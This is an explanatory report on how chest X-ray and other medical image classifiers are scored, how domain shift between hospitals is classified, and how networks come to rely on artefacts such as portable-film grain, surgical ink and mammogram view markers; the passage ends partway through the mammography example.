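# Testing medical image classifiers on other datasets: domain shift and hidden reliance on training-set artefacts

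## How a diagnostic image classifier is trained, tested and scored

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs a probability that the patient has a given disease. Developers train it by collecting many thousands of images that already have a diagnosis and running a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the diagnoses. They then measure how well it does on images not used in training.

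Those fresh images usually come from the same hospital as the training images, so a classifier can score well on them by picking up on things other than the disease, such as traces of a particular scanner or a chest drain that doctors put in after making the diagnosis. One way to look for this is to test the classifier on images from somewhere else, labelled for the same disease, and see whether its score falls. What a fall means depends a good deal on which score the researchers used and how they computed it.

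### From image to probability

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the grid of pixel brightnesses through many layers of small filters containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A chest X-ray is typically about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shrank each one to 224 by 224 before feeding it to the network. One network often outputs a separate probability for each of several findings. These need not add up to 1, since a patient can have both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

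Fitting usually starts from a network that already sorts everyday photographs, because this shortens the training. The procedure then runs through the medical images in small batches. For each image it compares the output $p$ with the label $y$ (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not) and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A pneumonia case that gets $p = 0.9$ costs 0.11, and one that gets $p = 0.1$ costs 2.30. After each batch the procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. (Healthy images can swamp this process. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, found that their network had trouble learning the diseased cases until they gave those cases extra weight in the loss.)

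The loss depends only on the label and the output, so a network that reaches the right probability from a mark in the corner of the film has the same loss as one that reaches it from the infected lung.

### Splitting the data by patient

A network with millions of weights can largely memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will classify new ones. Researchers therefore divide the data. Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients into a training set, which they used to set the weights, and 10% into a tuning set (often called a validation set), which they used for choices such as when to stop training. They kept the remaining 20% as a test set for measuring performance.

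The data are split by patient rather than by image because one person often contributes many images. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients, an average of nearly six each. If the images were split individually, the same patients would appear in both the training and test sets, and a network could score higher by recognising a patient's ribs or pacemaker. Wang and colleagues described only a random shuffle of the whole collection for the first version of their dataset, but for the enlarged version they shuffled by patient.

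Splitting by patient fixes that leak, but a larger limitation remains. Random assignment makes the test set resemble the training set in every respect, apart from sampling noise. Suppose half of a hospital's pneumonia patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, but only a tenth of its other patients are. Roughly the same proportions will hold in the training and test sets, so a network that relies on the look of portable films will benefit in both. The test score is a fair estimate of performance on further patients from the same hospital, machines and years, but it does not guarantee similar performance on other patients.

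Zech and colleagues state that a test score predicts future performance only if the test set reflects the data the classifier will be used on elsewhere. They therefore distinguish internal tests, which use held-out patients from the same source as the training data, from external tests, which use data for the same diagnosis from a source not used for training or tuning. The generalisation gap is the internal score minus the external score on the same measure.

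### Scores that need a threshold

The network outputs a probability, but a doctor must decide whether to treat, so someone has to choose a decision threshold above which the classifier flags an image as positive. With a threshold of 0.5, a radiograph that scores 0.62 is positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also produces more false alarms.

Once a threshold is set, three proportions describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. If it flags 90 out of 100 people with pneumonia, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. If it leaves 90 out of 100 people without pneumonia unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If the classifier flags 50 people and 40 of them have pneumonia, its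 PPV is 80%.

Sensitivity looks only at the ill and specificity only at the rest, so neither depends on how many there are of each. PPV mixes the two groups, and it therefore moves with prevalence, the share of cases in a dataset that have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sens}\cdot\pi}{\text{sens}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. The effect is large at the prevalences that researchers actually meet. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York carried a pneumonia label, against 1.0% of those from an Indiana network of hospitals. Here is what a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity does with 1,000 radiographs at about those two rates:

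| | Prevalence 34% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 340 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 306 | 9 |
| Without pneumonia | 660 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 66 | 99 |
| PPV | 306 / 372 = 82% | 9 / 108 = 8% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is equally good at telling ill from healthy in both columns, yet in the second, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of sensitivity and PPV, falls sharply along with PPV. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is the same in both columns, but at 1% prevalence even a program that never flags anybody is 99% accurate. In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), accuracy tended to be high when the disease was very common or very rare, and lower when about half the cases had it.

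So a fall in PPV or F1 on a second dataset may only mean that the disease is rarer there. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives an example with the Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of right and wrong calls, which drops from 0.70 to 0.56 between development and deployment while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The paper treats sensitivity and specificity as inherent properties of a method. This assumption is reasonable if the ill patients at the two hospitals are similar and the healthy patients are too, but it would fail if the second hospital had milder cases.

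Scores also depend on who sets the threshold and on what data. Zech and colleagues reset it on every test set to keep sensitivity at or above 95%, as a screening programme might want, so any loss of performance appears as lower specificity. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, chose their thresholds on validation data from the training source and kept them unchanged, arguing that a hospital can rarely readjust them when it adopts a model. Sensitivity and specificity can then both change, and a classifier that still ranks patients well can score badly because its outputs are all higher on the new data.

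### Scores that need no threshold

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, gets around the choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{ill}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{ill}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

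Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a classifier gives two ill patients outputs of 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy patients outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher output in five of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

If there were ten copies of each healthy patient, there would be 60 pairs, the ill patient would have the higher output in 50, and the AUC would still be 0.83. AUC does not change when only prevalence changes, which is why it is the usual measure for comparing hospitals where the disease is common with hospitals where it is rare. But if the second hospital's patients are also older or less ill, the outputs within the ill and healthy groups will shift, and the AUC can shift with them.

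The area under the precision-recall curve, by contrast, depends on the proportion of patients who are ill. The curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) over all thresholds. Its area is roughly the average of the PPVs calculated at each ill patient, going down the list from the highest output. In the small example, the first ill patient is at the top (1 right out of 1) and the second is third (2 right out of 3), so the average is 0.83. If each healthy patient is replaced by ten copies, the second ill patient is twelfth (2 right out of 12) and the average drops to 0.58.

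Real results show the same split. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested a network on 500 chest X-ray studies labelled by radiologists. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network reached an AUC of 0.97 and a precision-recall area of 0.91. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the AUC was still at least 0.9, but the precision-recall area was 0.44. Consolidation is much rarer, labelled in 7% of the training studies against 40% for effusion, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

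Neither area measures calibration, which is how well the output probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 radiographs given an output of 0.2 will have the disease. AUC depends only on how the outputs rank the radiographs, so dividing every output by ten would not change it. Calibration also suffers when prevalence changes. By Bayes' rule, a radiograph that deserves a probability of 50% at a hospital with 34% prevalence deserves only about 2% at a hospital with 1% prevalence, and a network trained at the first hospital does not adjust its outputs for the difference.

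*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first is whether a measure has its best expected value when the predicted probabilities are correct. The second is whether it either reflects purely statistical performance or properly weighs the consequences of different errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 that fails both, but it is still common in studies of chest X-rays.

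### The four public chest X-ray collections

Much of the evidence on external testing comes from chest X-rays, largely because hospitals have released several very large sets of them for research.

| Dataset | Source | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, USA | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, USA | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
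| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, USA | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | about 67,000 |

ChestX-ray14 is the enlarged version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues first released as ChestX-ray8. It contains only frontal views, while the other three also include side views. Each collection comes from a single institution, and the institutions see different people. MIMIC-CXR, for example, covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department and includes all their other chest X-rays at the hospital in those years, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. Rafferty and Rajan, however, describe it as intensive-care data.

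Software extracted most of the labels for the hundreds of thousands of images in these datasets from reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care. The CheXpert labeller, which Irvin and colleagues built, searches each report for mentions of 14 observations, including synonyms. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative ("no evidence of…") or uncertain ("may represent…"), and combines the mentions into one label per observation. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran this labeller alongside a second tool, NegBio. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the reports by hand, reading only the text and not the images, and trained a neural network on those reports to label the rest. All of this software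 makes mistakes, which is another reason a score can fall on a second dataset.

Datasets can also define the same label differently. The software for ChestX-ray14 filters out uncertain mentions, and 1.2% of the images are labelled as pneumonia. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate label. In its training set, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and another 8.3% are uncertain, so counting the uncertain studies as positive raises the prevalence of pneumonia to 10.7%.

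## What domain shift is and what kinds there are

Two hospitals can differ in how common a disease is, in their machines and patients, and in how somebody turned the radiologists' reports into labels. All of these are examples of domain shift. To define it, let $X$ stand for an image and $Y$ for its label. A domain is the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ that one source of data produces, such as one hospital in one period. It gives the probability of each combination of image and label. Domain shift is any difference between the distribution of the source $s$, on which developers trained the classifier, and that of the target $t$, on which they test or use it:

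$$P_s(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y)$$

Chance differences between two samples from one hospital are not domain shift, because both samples come from the same distribution. The definition is still broad enough to cover the differences between nearly any two hospitals. Predicting how a shift will affect a classifier requires knowing which part of the distribution changed.

### Four kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the joint distribution:

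$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

One multiplies how often an image turns up by the chance of disease given that image. The other multiplies the prevalence by how likely the image is among patients with that label. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use these pieces to define four kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.
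- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same.
- Conditional shift: $P(X\mid Y)$ changes.
- Concept shift: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

As a toy example, suppose a radiograph shows only whether the lung has a white patch. At the source hospital, 20% of patients have pneumonia, and the patch appears in 80% of them and in 10% of the other patients. Each of the other rows describes an invented target hospital.

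| | Films with a patch | Ill, if patch | Ill, if no patch | Prevalence | Patch, if ill | Patch, if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 24% | 67% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 48% | 67% | 5% | 35% | 92% | 25% |
| Label shift | 38% | 84% | 13% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Conditional shift | 18% | 56% | 12% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Concept shift | 24% | 85% | 5% | 24% | 84% | 5% |

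For a classifier that flags every image with a patch, sensitivity is the "patch, if ill" column and specificity is 100% minus the "patch, if healthy" column. Under label shift, sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that both stay the same for any fixed classifier. Its output depends on the label only through the image, so if ill patients' images look as they did before, it flags the same share of them. Under covariate shift, sensitivity rises to 92% and specificity falls to 75%, even though a patch indicates illness with the same probability as at the source.

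The four kinds overlap. In the label shift row, the chance of illness given a patch rises from 67% to 84%, as Bayes' rule requires when the disease becomes more common. This change in $P(Y\mid X)$ also meets the basic definition of concept shift. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Shift Happens* (2021) says concept shift occurs when both conditional distributions change while either $P(X)$ or $P(Y)$ stays the same, which would also include the conditional shift row above. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it as a change in the class boundaries, and so in what counts as a case. This is probably the most useful way to think of it.

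The inconsistent names are a bigger problem than the overlap. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) traces three names for a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed: "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "label shift". *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds "global drift". But Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, use "label shift" for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which most others call concept shift. A reader who confuses the two meanings will expect sensitivity to stay the same when it may change. This report uses "label shift" as Lipton and colleagues and most authors do, for a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed.

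### Which quantity stays fixed depends on what causes what

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how common each cause is. A lung, for example, reacts to an infection in much the same way whether ten people in town have it or ten thousand. So $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$ should stay the same when $P(\text{cause})$ changes. $P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect})$ depends on both and will usually change when either does.

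This gives two kinds of prediction task. In a causal task, the image causes the label, so the classifier predicts an effect from its cause. $P(Y\mid X)$ is then the mechanism, and there is no particular reason for it to change when the mix of images does. In an anticausal task, the label causes the image. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of the handwritten digit. Here $P(X\mid Y)$ is stable, and $P(Y\mid X)$ changes with the prevalence.

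Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest testing whether a prediction task is causal or anticausal by asking whether digitally editing the image before anyone labelled it could have changed the label. If the label for a photograph of a mole is a biopsy result, the edit could not have changed it, because the laboratory examined tissue, so the task is anticausal. If a doctor labelled the mole "suspicious" after looking at the photograph, the edit could have changed the label, so the task is causal. The same photographs can therefore belong to either task, depending on how they were labelled.

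Labels that software extracts from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. The radiologist looked at the film, which suggests that the image caused the label, but may also have known the patient's blood results. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state what they assume. Lipton and colleagues treat detecting pneumonia on X-rays as anticausal, while Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give predicting labels from medical images as their example of a causal task. Both readings are defensible, because the label can be taken to mean the disease itself, as in the anticausal reading, or what somebody wrote down after seeing the image. But in the big public chest X-ray collections, the label is an imperfect record of the disease, made partly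 from the image, so it would be rash to assume that either conditional distribution is the same at two hospitals.

A good deal hangs on the assumption. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for several months and then, in January, flags 5%. If the only change is in prevalence, its sensitivity and specificity are what they were, and one can work out the new prevalence without a single new label. Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that flags 14% of this month's films. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, then

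$$0.14 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)$$

and $\pi$ is 5%. Now suppose that the prevalence is really 1%, and that a new scanner has raised the false alarm rate from 10% to about 13%. The classifier again flags about 14% of films, and the same sum again gives 5%, which is wrong by a factor of five.

Causal tasks come with a warning too. Even if $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same everywhere, Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on finite data may favour a simple rule that fits well where training images were plentiful and badly where they were scarce. (The two assumptions can also hold together. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, if the image settles the label with certainty, a change in prevalence cannot alter $P(Y\mid X)$. Radiographs seldom settle pneumonia with certainty.)

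### The medical kinds

A formula in $X$ and $Y$ cannot separate a change in patients' bodies from a change in the machine that photographs them. Castro and colleagues therefore add a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of it. They then distinguish five kinds of shift:

| Kind | What changes | Type of task | Examples | Rough counterpart |
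|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P(X\mid Z)$ | Either | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | "Domain shift" in a narrow sense |
| Population | $P(Z)$ | Causal | Age, sex, diet, genetics | Covariate shift |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | Anticausal | Baseline prevalence, ratio of cases to controls | Label shift |
| Annotation | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Causal | Labelling policy, experience of the labellers | Concept shift |
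| Manifestation | $P(Z\mid Y)$ | Anticausal | How the disease shows in the body | Conditional shift |

(Castro and colleagues call the whole family "dataset shift". The broad sense of "domain shift" defined at the start covers all five.)

Population shift and manifestation shift both change the anatomy shown in the images. *RadEdit* (2023) distinguishes them by whether the change is related to the disease the classifier is meant to predict. It also includes patient positioning and markings on the image among the things that acquisition shift affects.

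Different kinds of shift need different remedies. For prevalence shift, developers who know the new prevalence can reweight the training cases to match it, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* adds that they need to recalibrate the classifier's outputs. For acquisition shift, they usually align the images and standardise the brightness. Annotation shift may require relabelling part of the data by hand, which is slow. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease looks in the new setting.

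They are most optimistic about population shift, where a classifier for a causal task should in principle carry over unchanged, provided the training data already cover the kinds of patient found at the target. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* describes a classifier outside those limits, which diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain shrinkage alone. It may do worse on younger adults who have the disease and on healthy older adults, whose brains may have shrunk anyway.

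Acquisition shift doesn't fit neatly into one category of the general scheme. Dombrowski and colleagues classify it as covariate shift, while Abdelsamea and colleagues mention scanner differences under both covariate and conditional shift. Suppose a new scanner blurs fine detail. A lung that looked smooth on the old scanner was probably healthy, but one that looks the same on the new scanner could have small nodules hidden by the blur. The probability of disease given the same image has risen, so this can't be pure covariate shift. Classifying all scanner differences as covariate shift assumes that the new scanner loses no diagnostic information.

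Training and target data can also differ because of how patients are selected for the dataset. Castro and colleagues treat this separately as sample selection, where the training and target patients come from one population but some process admits only part of it to the training data. For example, doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels underrepresents ordinary moles. Developers also cause a mismatch when they balance the numbers of ill and healthy cases for training, which creates a prevalence shift between the training data and the clinic.

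### Overfitting, leakage, drift and unusual inputs

Several other problems look like domain shift in a table of results. An overfitted network has memorised its training images, so it scores worse even on fresh ones from the same distribution. An internal test catches this. (It catches less if developers keep going back to the same test set to choose between versions, which is why Castro and colleagues advise against reusing it.)

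Having the same patients in the training and test splits inflates the internal score, which can produce a generalisation gap without any domain shift. Suppose a classifier's true AUC is 0.85 at both the training hospital and an external one, but shared patients raise the internal figure to 0.90. The measured gap is then 0.05.

Dombrowski and colleagues define drift as any change in the joint distribution between one time and a later one. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, point out that comparing two periods at one site is mathematically the same as comparing two sites. In practice, drift continues, so a hospital has to keep monitoring for it, whereas an external test compares fixed datasets once. Drift can also leave some scores unchanged. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models kept ranking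 patients about equally well but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. A random split of a long-running collection such as ChestX-ray14 hides drift, because both halves contain films from the whole period.

Flagging unusual inputs is a separate task from detecting domain shift because it concerns one image at a time. Guan and colleagues define an anomaly as an input outside the range of the training distribution, such as an unreadable image. One such image can arrive without any shift in the hospital's data as a whole. If pneumonia falls from 34% of radiographs to 1%, the data have shifted substantially, but every film may still look ordinary. Dombrowski and colleagues note that after drift one retrains or withdraws the model, while after an unusual input one keeps the model and distrusts only that output.

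### Three hard cases

If a hospital buys a new scanner and uses it mostly in intensive care, a classifier trained on the old scanner's films faces acquisition, population and prevalence shift together. Suppose 30% of the hospital's intensive care patients have pneumonia, compared with 5% of its other patients. If the old scanner took 10% of its films in intensive care, 7.5% of its films show pneumonia. If the new one takes 80% of its films there, the figure is 25%. Pneumonia is more prevalent in the new scanner's films even though it has become no more common in either group of patients.

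If the hospital retrains on films from both scanners, the look of the new machine's films becomes a clue to pneumonia, and the classifier may use it as a shortcut. Castro and colleagues describe the same problem with prostate scans. When image quality and patients' ages both differ between two settings, a model may learn to predict cancer from image quality. As with portable X-ray machines, an internal test would not reveal the problem, because it involves no domain shift.

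At another hospital, the radiologists' "possible pneumonia" counts as positive. This is annotation shift, because the same film would have a different label elsewhere, though it resembles prevalence shift because more films are labelled positive. If the uncertain pneumonia studies in CheXpert's training set count as positive, they make up 78% of all positives. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the definite cases and half of the uncertain ones. Its sensitivity is 90% if only definite cases count as positive and 59% if uncertain ones count too, even though the images and the classifier's outputs are the same. Under true prevalence shift, sensitivity would have stayed at 90%. Having readers from both hospitals label the same films distinguishes the two kinds of shift.

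The clinic that sees only early disease is the hardest of the three cases to categorise. The machine and labelling policy are unchanged, and the prevalence may be the same, but the signs of disease are fainter. If the labels are only "disease" and "no disease", this is manifestation shift. For example, a classifier that detects 90% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones has a sensitivity of 70% at a hospital with equal numbers of each and 50% at the clinic. If the labels instead record the stage as "none", "early" or "advanced", the same difference is prevalence shift, because each stage looks the same in both places and only its frequency differs. Prevalence shift is much easier to correct. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on how finely the labels divide the patients, and most public datasets do not grade severity.

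### Real datasets differ in several ways at once

Dombrowski and colleagues stress that several shifts can happen at once, and it is hard to find two public chest X-ray collections that differ in only one way. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, for example, differ in their hospitals, years, X-ray views and treatment of uncertain mentions. Positive pneumonia labels are about twice as common in CheXpert, but nobody can tell from that alone how much of the difference comes from the patients and how much from the labelling.

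A remedy for one kind of shift can also fail when another is present. Some methods for handling acquisition shift train the network to represent images from two hospitals in similar ways. Castro and colleagues warn that this can fail or do harm when the prevalence of disease differs too. If 30% of patients are ill at one hospital and 5% at the other, forcing the two sets of representations to match overall makes some healthy patients resemble ill ones.

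In the worst case, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ all change together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* excludes this case from its experiments on the grounds that the problem becomes essentially unlearnable. Shifts between real hospitals are rarely that severe, since pneumonia in Alicante looks much like pneumonia in Boston. But a single lower score at the second hospital could come from any of these shifts or from several together. To determine how much each shift contributed, researchers have to assume that something stayed the same.

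## What a training-set artefact is and how a classifier comes to rely on it

A score can fall at a second hospital because the classifier depended on something that only the first hospital's images contained. In the earlier example of portable X-ray machines, suppose that their films are slightly grainy and that the hospital uses them mainly in intensive care, where pneumonia is more common. Three terms describe what can go wrong:

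- An artefact is an image feature that comes from how people acquired, processed or selected the data, and not from the disease. In this example it is the grain.
- A confounder is a variable linked both to the look of the image and to the chance of disease. Here it is the ward.
- A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the training data through something other than the sign of disease the model is meant to detect. Here it would be "grainy film, so probably pneumonia".

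An artefact is a feature of the image, such as grain, a confounder is a circumstance at the hospital, such as the ward, and a shortcut is a rule the classifier learns that uses the artefact. A dataset can contain both an artefact and a confounder without the classifier learning the shortcut, so finding an artefact does not show that a classifier relies on it.

Many papers use these terms more loosely. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls image tags and noise "confounders". *SHORTKIT-ML* uses "shortcut" for the misleading signal rather than the rule the classifier learns.

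### Why a shortcut passes an internal test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. An overfitted rule works only on the training images, while the intended rule keeps working when the distribution changes.

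Their toy example has pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate them by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. All three rules give the right answers on new pictures with the same layout, so no test on such pictures can tell them apart. A simple network learned location, and when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because its design prevents it. The choice of network therefore affects which shortcuts are possible.)

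Geirhos and colleagues include failure on other data in their definition of a shortcut. This is awkward in medicine, because two hospitals may share a habit that produces the same artefact, and a classifier that relies on it could then pass an external test. Under their definition, that reliance would not count as a shortcut, so an external test could never miss one. The definition in the list above leaves open whether a shortcut fails on other data.

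### Why minimising training error gives no reason to avoid one

A classifier can come to rely on an artefact if the artefact is correlated with the label in the training data and the network can detect it. The artefact is usually also easier to learn or more predictive than the sign of disease, but it does not have to be, because even a weak artefact can improve the predictions of a network that also uses information from the lungs.

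Take a group of radiographs whose lungs all look equally doubtful, and suppose that 20% of these patients have pneumonia. A technician's marker appears on 60% of the ill patients' films and on 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for a film with the marker are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}=0.75$$

which is a probability of 43%. For a film without the marker it is 11%. A classifier that ignores the marker and gives every film 20% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. One that gives 43% and 11% has an average loss of 0.44. At this hospital the classifier that reads the marker really is better, on the training images and on an internal test alike. More films from the same hospital would not change this, since the marker would still appear on 60% of one group and 20% of the other. Geirhos and colleagues likewise point out that shortcut opportunities do not disappear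 when datasets get bigger.

An artefact can also slow down the learning of the disease itself. In a simple classifier, the output $p$ comes from a raw score $z = w_a a + w_d d$ through the logistic function, where $a$ measures the artefact and $d$ the sign of disease. Training changes the weight $w_d$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_d} = (p-y)\,d$$

When the output for an ill patient ($y=1$) is still 0.5, the factor $p-y$ is −0.5. Once the artefact alone has raised the output to 0.95, the factor is −0.05, and the weight on the sign of disease changes a tenth as fast. A deep network also has to learn to extract $d$ from the pixels, and a faint shadow in the lung is much harder to extract than a bright letter in the corner. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues say that cross-entropy loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that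 the usual training procedure tends to produce simple functions anyway.

### Planting an artefact on purpose

Juodelyte and colleagues tested these conditions by adding artefacts to chest X-rays and CT scans. They applied a small tag, slight smoothing or noise to 0, 10, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images that showed a lung mass, and trained networks to find the mass. They then tested each network on images with the same pattern and on images with the pattern reversed, so that the artefact appeared on the healthy images instead.

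As the link between artefact and label grew stronger, the AUC rose on the matching test and fell on the reversed one, so the matching test alone would not have revealed the networks' reliance on the artefact. For tagged CT scans, the AUC on the reversed test dropped from 0.84 to 0.02 in networks first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. An AUC of 0.02 means the network ranked almost every tagged healthy scan above almost every scan with a mass.

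How easily a network could detect the artefact also mattered. The noise was too faint for a person to see, yet networks relied on it heavily in X-rays. When Juodelyte and colleagues added noise to every image, at one level for ill patients and another for healthy ones, performance fell less on the reversed test. Telling two levels of noise apart is probably harder than detecting whether there is any.

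A network's earlier training also affected how much it relied on the artefact. With the tag, networks first trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans, fell only to 0.22 on the reversed test. With the smoothing, they fell from 0.83 to 0.60, while networks first trained on ImageNet fell from 0.70 to 0.01. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet leads a network to look for letters, because they help it recognise things like computer keyboards. Starting from medical images did not always help, though. Networks trained on RadImageNet, which contains no X-rays, relied on noise in X-rays about as much as the ImageNet networks did.

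Networks that started from random weights seemed unaffected on the X-rays only because they labelled every patient healthy. On the CT set, which had equal numbers of images from ill and healthy patients, they did about as badly as the networks pretrained on ImageNet.

These experiments probably exaggerate how strongly a typical classifier relies on an artefact, because the training and tuning sets were deliberately small (248 X-rays and 500 CT slices) and a planted tag looks the same every time. But Juodelyte and colleagues found the same pattern with patient sex, which they had not added to the images. They selected X-rays so that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was more common in women, and the AUC on the reversed test again fell as the link between sex and atelectasis grew stronger.

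They also sort the features that can mislead a classifier into four kinds:

| Level | Kind | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Sex, age, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Properties of organs, variations in disease |
| Environment | External | Hospital devices, image tags |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, differences in brightness |

The two environmental kinds are artefacts in the strict sense. Demographic attributes are often proxies for something more specific, as ethnicity is for skin colour in photographs of moles. Knowing whether the network responds to the attribute or to the more specific feature makes it easier to choose a remedy.

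### Ink on the skin

Surgeons mark skin with gentian violet ink, which shows up in close-up photographs of moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how the ink affected a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 pigmented lesions. The medical news outlet Healio (2019) reported that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, because it called more benign moles melanomas.

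A likely explanation is that doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, so ink was associated with melanoma in the training images. Ink is a problem in a dataset if it is associated with the label there. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept the images with ink, on the grounds that its data contained no benign moles and every lesion needed removal. This argument is reasonable but incomplete because, as the paper notes, doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often than thin ones.

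### Letters on a mammogram

A mammogram often carries a view marker, which is a label burned into the image to show which breast it is and from which angle. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, removed all the breast tissue from their images, left only the markers, and trained a network to predict cancer from what remained. On American screening exams it reached an AUC of 0.691, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.644 to 0.736. (A company, Whiterabbit AI, funded the study.)

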